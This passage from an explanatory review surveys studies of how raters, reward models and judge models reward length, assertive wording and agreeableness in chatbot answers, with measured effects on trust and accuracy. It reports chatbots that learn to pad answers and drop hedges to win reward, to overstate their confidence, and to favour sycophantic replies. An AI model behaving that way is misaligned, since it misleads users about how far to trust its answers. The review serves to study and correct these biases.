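DeVilling adds that good calibration doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its internal estimates are perfectly calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, its users will trust 15 wrong ones. This is a fair criticism of tests that look only at a model's internal probabilities. It applies less to tests of the wording users read, since flat assertions that are right 70% of the time are overconfident. These tests still can't catch a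 single lucky guess, as in the Tokyo example.

The standard that DeVilling proposes is a ratio:

$$\Phi = \frac{\text{expected confidence of the wording}}{\text{expected support from evidence}}$$

A value near one means the wording suits the evidence. A much higher value means overreach, and a much lower one means needless hedging. DeVilling concedes that how to measure the support from evidence is an unsolved problem, and the paper is conceptual, with no new data.

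The best reply comes from the ratio itself, which also counts too little confidence as a fault. DeVilling has no objection to a chatbot saying flatly that the Earth orbits the Sun. The argument therefore supports raters who dislike hedging on well-established matters, and it gives no reason to treat confidence as spurious everywhere. DeVilling also overstates the case by claiming that truth has no influence on rewards of this kind. Wu and Aji's experts strongly favoured correct answers over badly wrong ones, and even the crowd workers slightly favoured them. But a rater who reads "3:47 PM" can't tell from the wording whether the chatbot consulted a clock or made the time up, so a preference for confident answers rewards the answer in either case.

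## Length: whether longer answers say more

Ordinary preference data can't show whether raters who pick the longer answer want the extra information or just the extra words. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to add words without adding much information, and their results suggest that the extra words sway people less than they sway reward models.

### Training mostly bought length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how much of what RLHF achieves comes simply from longer answers. They used seven-billion-parameter models, which are small by today's standards, and three datasets of web answers, forum posts and automatically labelled dialogues. They checked how often the preferred answer was the longer one, then trained a policy on each dataset.

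| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web answers, chosen by raters | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Forum answers, ranked by upvotes | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Dialogues, labelled automatically | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. On the web answers, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all the improvement came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for less of the improvement on the forum answers, partly because they were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

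The people who rated the web answers favoured length only slightly. A reward model with length as its only input would need to score the longer answer just 0.23 points higher to match their choices. This dataset leaned least towards length, yet training on it was the most driven by length, probably because there was little else for the reward model to learn. On new pairs, the model agreed with the raters 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer answer. When the researchers removed training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, agreement fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. When reward models trained without this balancing were confidently wrong, they had nearly always favoured the longer answer.

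The same treatment worked better on the forum data. The reward model still matched the upvotes 62% of the time, and the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before any training. Judge models preferred these answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. Perhaps a reward model can learn to judge technical answers more easily than open-ended explanations.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a ruler. The new reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length $L$:

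$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

When the length reward has a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores one and an answer of 78 tokens scores a half. Judge models compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. On the web answers, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons, and the policy trained with a real reward model won 58%. On the dialogues, the length-only policy won 64% and the reward-model policy won 63%.

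Another test suggests that length alone doesn't explain the judge models' preferences. The researchers took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On the web answers, these averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 from the policy trained on length, but won only 48% of comparisons. On the dialogues, they were also longer than the policy's answers, and won 52%.

Singhal and colleagues think the penalty for straying from the starting model explains the difference. Repetitive filler would have incurred a large penalty, so the policy may have had to reach its target length by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the answers got longer and the win rates fell to 53% on the web answers and 51% on the dialogues. So even a reward for length alone may have made answers more informative, provided that something else discouraged padding.

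### Repetition loses and detail wins

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judgements mainly because longer answers contain more information. They split an answer's quality, as a judge perceives it, into two parts:

$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which usually grows with length.

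The test used the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a collection of prompts for comparing chatbots. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer to each instruction and then several altered versions. GPT-4 also judged each version against the ordinary answer, so an equally good version should win half the time.

One version was the ordinary answer pasted three times, which added length but no information. Its win rate fell below 50%, though a judge that favored length for its own sake would have preferred it. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the ordinary ones. But GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones.

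Nobody could miss a triple paste, though, and real padding is harder to spot because it rephrases. The tests also depended on a judge model, which might want different things from people. Hu and colleagues therefore had people compare some of the answers as well. People preferred the detailed answer to the ordinary one 62% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 66% of the time. People preferred the concise answer only 11% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-4, so they were even harder on brevity than the judge model was. (A common statistical correction for length gave the concise answers a win rate of 35%, which is much further from people's verdict.)

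In a second test, each version was compared with an answer of similar length, which GPT-4 had written to fit a range 200 words wide. People now preferred the detailed answers 56% of the time and the concise ones 30% of the time, both about half as far from 50% as before. A longer competing answer also has room for more information, so this result doesn't mean that half of the original preference was for length alone.

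The weakest part of the argument is the measure of information. Hu and colleagues use an entropy formula that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for quantum mechanics:

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

For text, the $\lambda_i$ are the shares of a language model's internal representation that lie in each direction, and they add up to one. $H$ is zero if the whole representation lies in one direction and $\log 8$, or about 2.1, if it is spread evenly over eight. Repeating the text adds no new directions, so by this measure an answer pasted three times holds no more information than the same answer given once.

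Information mass measures variety, which isn't the same as usefulness. A false date can add as much variety as a true one, and a paragraph on the history of egg farming would raise the entropy of an answer about boiling an egg. The answers full of unrelated detail had about as much information mass as the ordinary answers, yet they lost. Hu and colleagues attribute this to low desirability. But if desirability accounts for whatever entropy doesn't explain, it is hard to see what result could refute the theory.

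The experiments are still good evidence that repetition doesn't make an answer more likely to be preferred, and that people often want more detail than a concise answer gives. They don't show that a judge can always tell useful detail from useless detail. One of Hu and colleagues' prompts was a question about whether a tweet that calls a woman an idiot is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one, presumably because the question didn't need a long answer.

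### People reject padding that reward models accept

A detailed answer contains more information than an ordinary one, so people may have good reason to prefer it. Comparing answers that have the same content but different lengths can show whether people also prefer length itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to this comparison with their pairs of rewritten answers.

GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions that people had asked chatbots on Arena. It was then told to make each answer longer "but change *nothing* else", and to shorten the longer version under the same condition. Raters compared the two rewrites.

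The researchers made 100 such pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The sycophancy pairs used invented questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most raters came from the survey site Prolific and had to explain each choice in writing. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions were technical. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three judge models compared them.

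On average across the five features, people slightly disfavored responses with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with winning), while the reward models clearly favored them (+0.36). But people and reward models favored lists about equally.

The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. For sycophancy, people split about evenly and the reward models were close to them, but the judge models chose the more agreeable version about 75–85% of the time. Although their overall rates were similar, the reward models and the human majority picked different answers in about 41% of the sycophancy pairs.

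These results count against the claim that chatbots ramble because people like rambling. When the longer answer had roughly the same content as the shorter one, people rejected it about two-thirds of the time. Together with Hu and colleagues' human comparisons, this suggests that people favor longer answers only when the extra length adds detail.

It is less clear why the reward models favor longer answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the models' training data and found that length correlated with the recorded choices about as strongly as it did with people's choices between the rewrites. So the models don't seem to simply reproduce the correlation in the labels. They may have learned too much from a small number of easy examples, as Singhal and colleagues suspected of their own reward models.

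The experiment tests padding, and perhaps bad prose, more than length in general, because GPT-4o could hardly make an answer longer without adding content and still write well. In the sample pair about exercise, the short version refers to better cardiovascular health, while the long one refers to "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality". A rater might reject the long version because it is stodgy, not because it is long.

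The raters also often disagreed with one another. Removing ties and three-way splits left 89 of the 100 length pairs, with an agreement rate of 71.9%. This measure counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so it can't fall below 67%, and a rate of 71.9% means that only about one pair in six was unanimous. Random disagreement would push the overall result towards 50%, so it doesn't explain why people rejected the longer version so often, but it does explain some of the apparent conflict between people and reward models.

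Wu and Aji's crowd workers preferred long answers with serious errors to correct answers half as long. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence above, because the long answers had room for more advice and the workers didn't have to justify their choices. People who reject padding when they look closely may still accept it when they are in a hurry.

Judge models still show some preference for longer answers. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers. When people had rated two answers as tied, every model tended to prefer the longer one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judge models ranked medical answers 1.31 places higher for each doubling of length in one set of questions, and up to three places higher in a set of longer conversations. That comparison used answers to the same question but did not control for the information they contained, so the longer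 answers may have deserved some of their higher ranking.

Judge models sometimes favor longer answers only slightly more than people do. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), people and judge models scored answers to questions about software code. The judge models' scores rose relative to people's as answers got longer, but length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap. Perhaps qualities other than correctness have less influence on a judge's score when the question is about code.

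### Longer explanations raise trust in wrong answers too

Chatbots often write far more than a question requires. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared their answers with reference answers, using the reference length as a proxy for sufficient length. Models from the GPT-4 family and several open families mostly wrote three to ten times as much as the reference, and some others often wrote more than ten times as much. These models are no longer new, but the comparison raises the question of how the extra text affects readers, who, unlike raters, see only one answer.

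Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of an explanation while keeping the answer the same. Their 179 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics, and others were trivia.

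The bare version was a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with a median of nine words. The short version added a brief reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. The long version had a median of 64 to 115 words. The researchers also varied how sure the explanation sounded, but balanced this across the three lengths.

Participants trusted an answer more when it came with a short explanation than with none, and more still when the explanation was long. The answer was the same in each case, so the added trust couldn't reflect added accuracy. The longer text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones either. When a right answer and a wrong answer were paired at random, participants had rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%. The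 models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

The participants had some reason to trust longer explanations, because a person who can explain an answer at length usually knows more than one who can't. Steyvers and colleagues broke that link by choosing the length themselves without telling the participants. They also picked questions that the models found hard, so the models were right only about 50% to 63% of the time. But this justifies only the rise in trust. The longer explanations also gave participants more reasoning to check, which didn't help them. Most of them didn't know the subjects, and experts might have done better.

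A larger experiment found much the same for right and wrong answers separately. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An imaginary chatbot called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. Some of its answers were a single sentence, and others added an explanation but stayed under 180 words in total. Some also had links to sources.

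| Response, without sources | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Rating of justification when right (1–7) | Rating of justification when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. People also rated the explanations for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. When Theta was right, 28% of people said they were likely to ask a follow-up question after an answer with an explanation, compared with 71% after an answer without one. People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people got wrong.

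An explanation raised people's accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. On those averages, explanations would still help overall as long as the chatbot was right more than about 30% of the time. But they would help because people deferred to a chatbot that was usually right, not because the explanations showed them when to believe it.

Extra text was more useful when it gave people something they could check. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to a question about Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. With a one-sentence answer, they would not have seen the contradiction. However, the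 researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

Adding source links to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. So people don't always use the extra material in long answers badly. Sources made them somewhat better at judging Theta's answers, while explanations mostly made Theta more persuasive.

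### More truths and more errors

Length can also change how much of an answer is true. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They asked for about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words and changed nothing else in the prompt.

A language model then split each answer into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia, and against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. On a sample of 786 facts, this method agreed with the majority of three human checkers 89% of the time. The measure of interest was factual precision, the share of an answer's facts that the sources supported:

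$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported facts}}{\text{all facts in the answer}}$$

Longer answers were slightly less accurate fact by fact. In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The researchers tested three explanations for the decline. The first was that an early mistake leads to later ones. They changed a fact in the first sentence of a biography, such as a date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the following sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence, so the error didn't spread. The second was that the model loses accuracy simply because it has already written a lot. But GPT-4o's 200-word passages about a person's career were about as accurate after 400 words on the person's early life as after 100.

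The explanation that held up was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's life, either all on one part of it or split evenly between two parts. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the text covered two parts. The model apparently starts with its most reliable facts and adds less reliable ones when it has to keep going. In one example, a 200-word biography of an Indian judge added that he became a chief justice in 2009. The 100-word version had left out that claim and dated the appointment to 2010.

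A longer answer can therefore contain both more truths and more errors. Suppose a biography contains 20 facts per 100 words. At the measured precision, a 100-word biography would have about 19 true facts and one false one, while a 500-word biography would have about 90 true facts and nine or ten false ones.

With these numbers, the longer biography is better unless a false claim does more than about eight and a half times as much harm as a true one does good. Someone who wants a general impression of the judge's career might reasonably accept the extra errors, but someone writing his obituary might not, and would have to check 100 facts rather than 20.

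Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o. A model with more knowledge or access to search should be able to write longer answers before its accuracy falls. They also measured only precision, and suggest that future measures include how much an answer covers. A rater who doesn't check the facts, by contrast, will notice the extra coverage but miss the extra errors, so the 500-word biography will seem to have five times as many facts.

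## Confidence: whether assertive answers are more often right

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether a renewed passport will arrive before a trip in five weeks. People might call the reply confident if it gives a direct answer ("Pay for the faster service"), uses forceful wording ("It definitely won't arrive in time") or states a probability ("There's about a 30% chance that it will arrive in time"). These replies help the traveller in different ways.

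A traveller or someone choosing a mortgage has to act on the answer they get, so directness may be part of its quality. Forceful wording and stated probabilities are claims about how likely something is to be true, so they are useful only if they are calibrated. If a chatbot puts "definitely" in front of every answer, users can't use the word to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

### Telling a model to sound sure

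Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters miss more errors when an answer sounds assertive. They gave five language models requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, along with instructions about tone that the raters couldn't see. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well. Another told it to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if it didn't. Two more asked for complex or simple language, and a fifth set of answers had no such instruction.

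This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowd workers scored the answers' overall quality from one to five, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 for errors themselves. The error rates below exclude refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
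| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowd workers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate. The workers found errors in cautious answers more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers only about an eleventh as often. The workers were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned only 60p for each pair of answers.

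An earlier part of the study suggests why tone might hide errors. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less true than the others, yet crowd workers marked them as factually wrong more often. The workers seem to have let their general impression of each answer influence their search for errors.

The researchers' own figures for error rates are less certain than they look in the table. The percentages fit 14 wrong answers out of 57 for the assertive instruction and 6 out of 48 for the cautious one, a difference that could be due to chance. The cautious answers also had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Models also refused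 24% of requests when given the cautious instruction, compared with 3.5% when given no instruction.

About 11 of the complex answers were wrong, compared with 15 of the simple ones, which is an even smaller difference. A rater who trusted technical vocabulary would still have done slightly better than one who ignored it.

Across the answers, rated assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which caused which, so this doesn't establish that raters reward bluster. A reply that explains how to make the wrong drink deserves a low score, however modest it sounds. The assertiveness question was also poorly worded. It asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, so a rater who found an answer convincing because it was good had a reason to rate it as assertive.

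Hosking and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. The larger of the two models from Cohere, where the researchers worked, sounded less assertive at the same quality. This comparison shows that an answer can score well while sounding less assertive, but it can't show that RLHF caused the difference, because the models differed in many other ways.

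### Raters dislike hedging more than they like force

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) separated forceful wording ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") from plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") and hedging ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"). They looked for each kind in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model.

Forceful wording was slightly less common in the texts raters preferred (2.72%) than in those they rejected (2.95%), although it should have been more common if raters liked it. Hedging was also less common in preferred texts (4.47%) than in rejected ones (5.02%). When the two texts in a pair differed in forcefulness or hedging, raters chose plain text 9% more often than forceful text. They chose hedged text 8% less often than forceful text and 9% less often than plain text.

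When raters dislike hedging, a policy trained on their ratings can score higher just by dropping phrases such as "I think", and readers can then no longer tell its guesses from its reliable answers. Penalizing words such as "definitely" would not fix this, because training gives the policy no particular incentive to add them. That penalty could work if raters favored forceful wording instead.

Readers don't treat plain statements as neutral, either. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer. The participants had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was forceful and about as often when it was plain, but only about 10% of the time when it was hedged. A model can therefore sound overconfident without using a single confident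 word. Removing the bluster won't solve this, so developers also need to keep the hedges where the model has reason to doubt its answer. (A length penalty can make matters worse, as Lamparth and colleagues found.)

Zhou and colleagues call the raters' dislike of hedging a bias, but it may be partly justified. The hedged and unhedged answers in the preference datasets weren't matched on content, so the hedged ones may have been worse. The same paper has some evidence that hedged answers are less accurate. The researchers gave nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions, mostly with prompts that asked the models to indicate how certain they were. Forceful answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

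Assertive answers were more often right, so a rater who knew nothing about the subject would have done well to prefer them. But answers that said "I'm certain" were wrong almost half the time. Confidence helped rank these answers but greatly overstated how likely they were to be right.

This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' results, because the models in Zhou and colleagues' test could vary their wording with the question. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, an instruction fixed the tone before the question was given. Training that rewards confidence regardless of accuracy is more like that instruction.

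### Reward models penalize doubt heavily

The reward model trained on those four datasets favored plain wording over hedging much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues found that it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, forceful ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. That figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because the test used openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them. But the model's ranking matches the datasets, with plain statements first and hedged ones last.

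Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. To each answer they added a line such as "Confidence: 8", with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence, and they included a prompt that explained the scale.

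When two copies of the same answer differed only in their stated confidence score, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score. They did so even for the worse answer in a pair, where a low score would have been more appropriate. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

Leng and colleagues also compared chatbots before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores.

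Newer reward models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that then led the updated RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to general knowledge.

They argue that a good reward model should score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a direct wrong answer. On average, the models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6 percentage points when only the right answer was hedged. The oldest model lost only 9.4 points, but its accuracy was already close to chance. The leaderboard's top model lost 27.1 points, falling from about 73% to 46%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

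Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining the models. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones with the same content. The difference between the averages gives a direction, $p$, which roughly stands for hedging. They then removed the part of each new answer's list that lay along that direction:

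$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here $p$ has length one, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that part to remove, with $\alpha = 1$ removing all of it. The table shows how this affected the leaderboard's top model, averaged over the four sets of questions. In the last two rows, the model "knew" the answer if it ranked the right answer first when none of the answers were hedged.

| Choice made by the reward model | Before | After |
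|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer over direct wrong answer | 5% | 60% |
| Hedged right answer over direct wrong answer | 46% | 72% |
| Direct right answer over hedged right answer, when it knew the answer | 98% | 65% |
| Direct right answer over hedged right answer, when it didn't know | 94% | 39% |

Before the correction, the model scored direct wording higher almost regardless of whether it could identify the right answer. Afterwards, its scores for direct wording depended much more on whether it could. Across all five models, the average penalty for hedging a right answer fell to nearly zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

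But the correction also made the top model less likely to prefer the direct version when it could identify the right answer. It should nearly always have preferred that version in these cases, but did so only about two-thirds of the time. Fein and colleagues found a similar problem when they added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether that model could identify the right answer. A high correlation would mean that the model favoured confidence when it could identify the answer.

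For one model, the full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the leaderboard's top model, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. That model's preference for confident labels had apparently carried some information, which the correction removed along with the bias. A half-strength correction ($\alpha = 0.5$) avoided this damage and raised the correlation at least slightly in all five models. But a developer would have to find the right strength for each reward model, and overshooting to $\alpha = 1.5$ reduced the correlation to almost zero in most of them.

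Fein and colleagues didn't train chatbots with the corrected scores, so it isn't clear whether such chatbots would hedge in the right places. They did examine 257 cases outside the original question sets in which the correction changed a reward model's choice. A judge model rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain than the ones they replaced (3.29 out of 10 compared with 2.40). The correction therefore made the reward models more tolerant of doubt, but these ratings don't show whether the doubt was justified.

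### People believe confidence until they can check it

Psychologists have studied the same problem with witnesses and advisers. People usually start by assuming that a confident person is more likely to be right (the confidence heuristic), but they can stop relying on confidence when they learn that the person has been wrong.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked college students to judge the testimony of witnesses. In one case, described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, two witnesses had seen a car accident. The students at first found the confident witness more credible. They switched to the unconfident one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that the confident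 witness's confidence was unreliable. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether a witness was confident about the right things, rather than on confidence or accuracy alone.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when accuracy is harder to discover. In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and accurate estimates raised their chances of winning cash prizes. Each person had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, some advisers always named the right ten-pound band, while others were off by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs.

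With this feedback, accurate advisers gained from sounding confident, but confident advisers who were inaccurate got low credibility ratings. In the second study, information about accuracy was either unavailable or cost money, and confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser was more confident. This may be the worst effect of unearned confidence, because people who don't check the record are less likely to discover that the confidence is unearned.

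Like the people in the second study, raters usually don't learn the right answer afterwards, and the next pair of answers they see may come from different models. So the finding that people punish overconfidence gives little reason to expect the same in preference data. It is more likely to apply to chatbot users, who return to the same system and sometimes find out that it was wrong.

Even they may learn slowly. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a game with an imaginary AI system called Marvin, and told them their result after each round. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin was forceful only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

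Another group saw five forceful wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% in the last 30, even though Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable by then. A third group saw five hedged right answers in the first 20 rounds. They did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. These figures are rough, with only 25 people in each group, but they suggest that misplaced confidence does more lasting damage than misplaced doubt. Training with a reward model that penalizes hedging would teach the opposite.

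### Making confidence pay only when it is warranted

If developers know which answers are right, they can reward confidence without encouraging bluffing. They need a *proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which honesty gives the best expected score. The best-known example comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Written so that higher scores are better, it is:

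$$\text{score} = 1 - (\text{stated probability} - \text{outcome})^2$$

An answer's score is 1 minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if right and 0.19 if wrong, while one given with 60% confidence scores 0.84 if right and 0.64 if wrong. Confident right answers therefore score highest, followed by less confident right answers, less confident wrong answers and confident wrong answers, which is the order Fein and colleagues wanted from a reward model. Raising confidence from 60% to 90% gains 0.15 when the answer is right but loses 0.45 when it is wrong.

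| How often the answers are right | Average score when stating 60% | Average score when stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.91 |

A model loses points by claiming 90% confidence when it is right 60% of the time, or 60% confidence when it is right 90% of the time. Of these two claims, 90% scores better only if the model is right more than 75% of the time.

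Some scoring rules penalize confident errors but still train a model to overstate its confidence. Suppose the score were the stated probability when the answer is right, and one minus that probability when it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time would average 0.52 by honestly stating 60%, 0.58 by stating 90%, and 0.60 by claiming to be certain.

The Brier score also rewards a model for giving lower confidence to its doubtful answers. A model that is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% of the time on the rest is right 60% of the time overall. It is perfectly calibrated whether it states 60% for every answer or 90% and 30% in the right places, but it averages 0.76 the first way and 0.85 the second. The second way is more useful because users can tell which answers to check.

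Scoring rules need a known right answer, which many chatbot requests, such as one for a wedding speech, don't have. Leng and colleagues tried to get around this by using a reward model's scores as a stand-in for correctness. They tested two methods on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

One method retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. It learns to prefer high confidence on answers that won their original comparison and low confidence on answers that lost. The other method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence, scores the answer by itself, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

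$$\text{new reward} = \text{score} + 2 \times (\text{score} - \text{average}) \times (\text{confidence} - 0.5)$$

If the average score is 2, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 with 90% confidence and 3.2 with 60%. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 with 90% and 0.8 with 60%. So higher confidence raises the reward for better-than-average answers and lowers it for worse ones. This is much better than using a reward model that favours confidence regardless of quality.

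This reward still isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of writing the answer that scores 3 and a 40% chance of writing the one that scores 1. It would average 2.24 by stating 60% confidence, 2.36 by stating 90%, and 2.40 by stating 100%. A policy that fully exploited the reward would state 100% confidence whenever its expected score was above average and 0% otherwise.

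Calibration still improved. Leng and colleagues measured it by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. When Llama 3 answered common-sense questions without showing its reasoning, the average gap was 17 percentage points with ordinary RLHF, 12 with the retrained reward model and 5 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy stayed at about 77%, and scores on two general chatbot tests changed little.

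But the models' stated confidence didn't become much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. After ordinary RLHF, a randomly chosen right answer to a common-sense question had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was still 58% with the adjusted reward and was 56% with the retrained reward model. The training had mostly taught Llama 3 to state lower confidence overall, which helps users decide how far to trust it in general but not which answers to check.

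The adjusted reward also helped least on school mathematics problems answered without written working, where overconfidence was worst. After ordinary RLHF, the model was right about 11% of the time on these problems, and its stated confidence was too high by an average of 88 points. The adjusted reward reduced that gap only to 80.

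## Warmth: whether a friendly tone is part of a good answer

Warmth is more plausibly part of quality than length or confidence is, because a phrase like "I'm sorry to hear that" is useful only if it does the reader some good. A developer can't check that phrase against how often the chatbot is right, as they can with its stated confidence. Warmth is also the feature most easily confused with a fault, because agreeing with people is one way to be pleasant to them.

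### Four kinds of friendliness

Suppose a learner driver tells a chatbot that she has failed her test for the third time. She thinks the examiner was unfair, because all she did was roll slowly through a stop sign. A friendly reply might include any of these:

- Courtesy: "Thanks for explaining what happened."
- Empathy: "A third fail must be really disheartening."
- Encouragement: "You did everything else well, so you're close to passing."
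- Agreement: "You're right, that was unfair."

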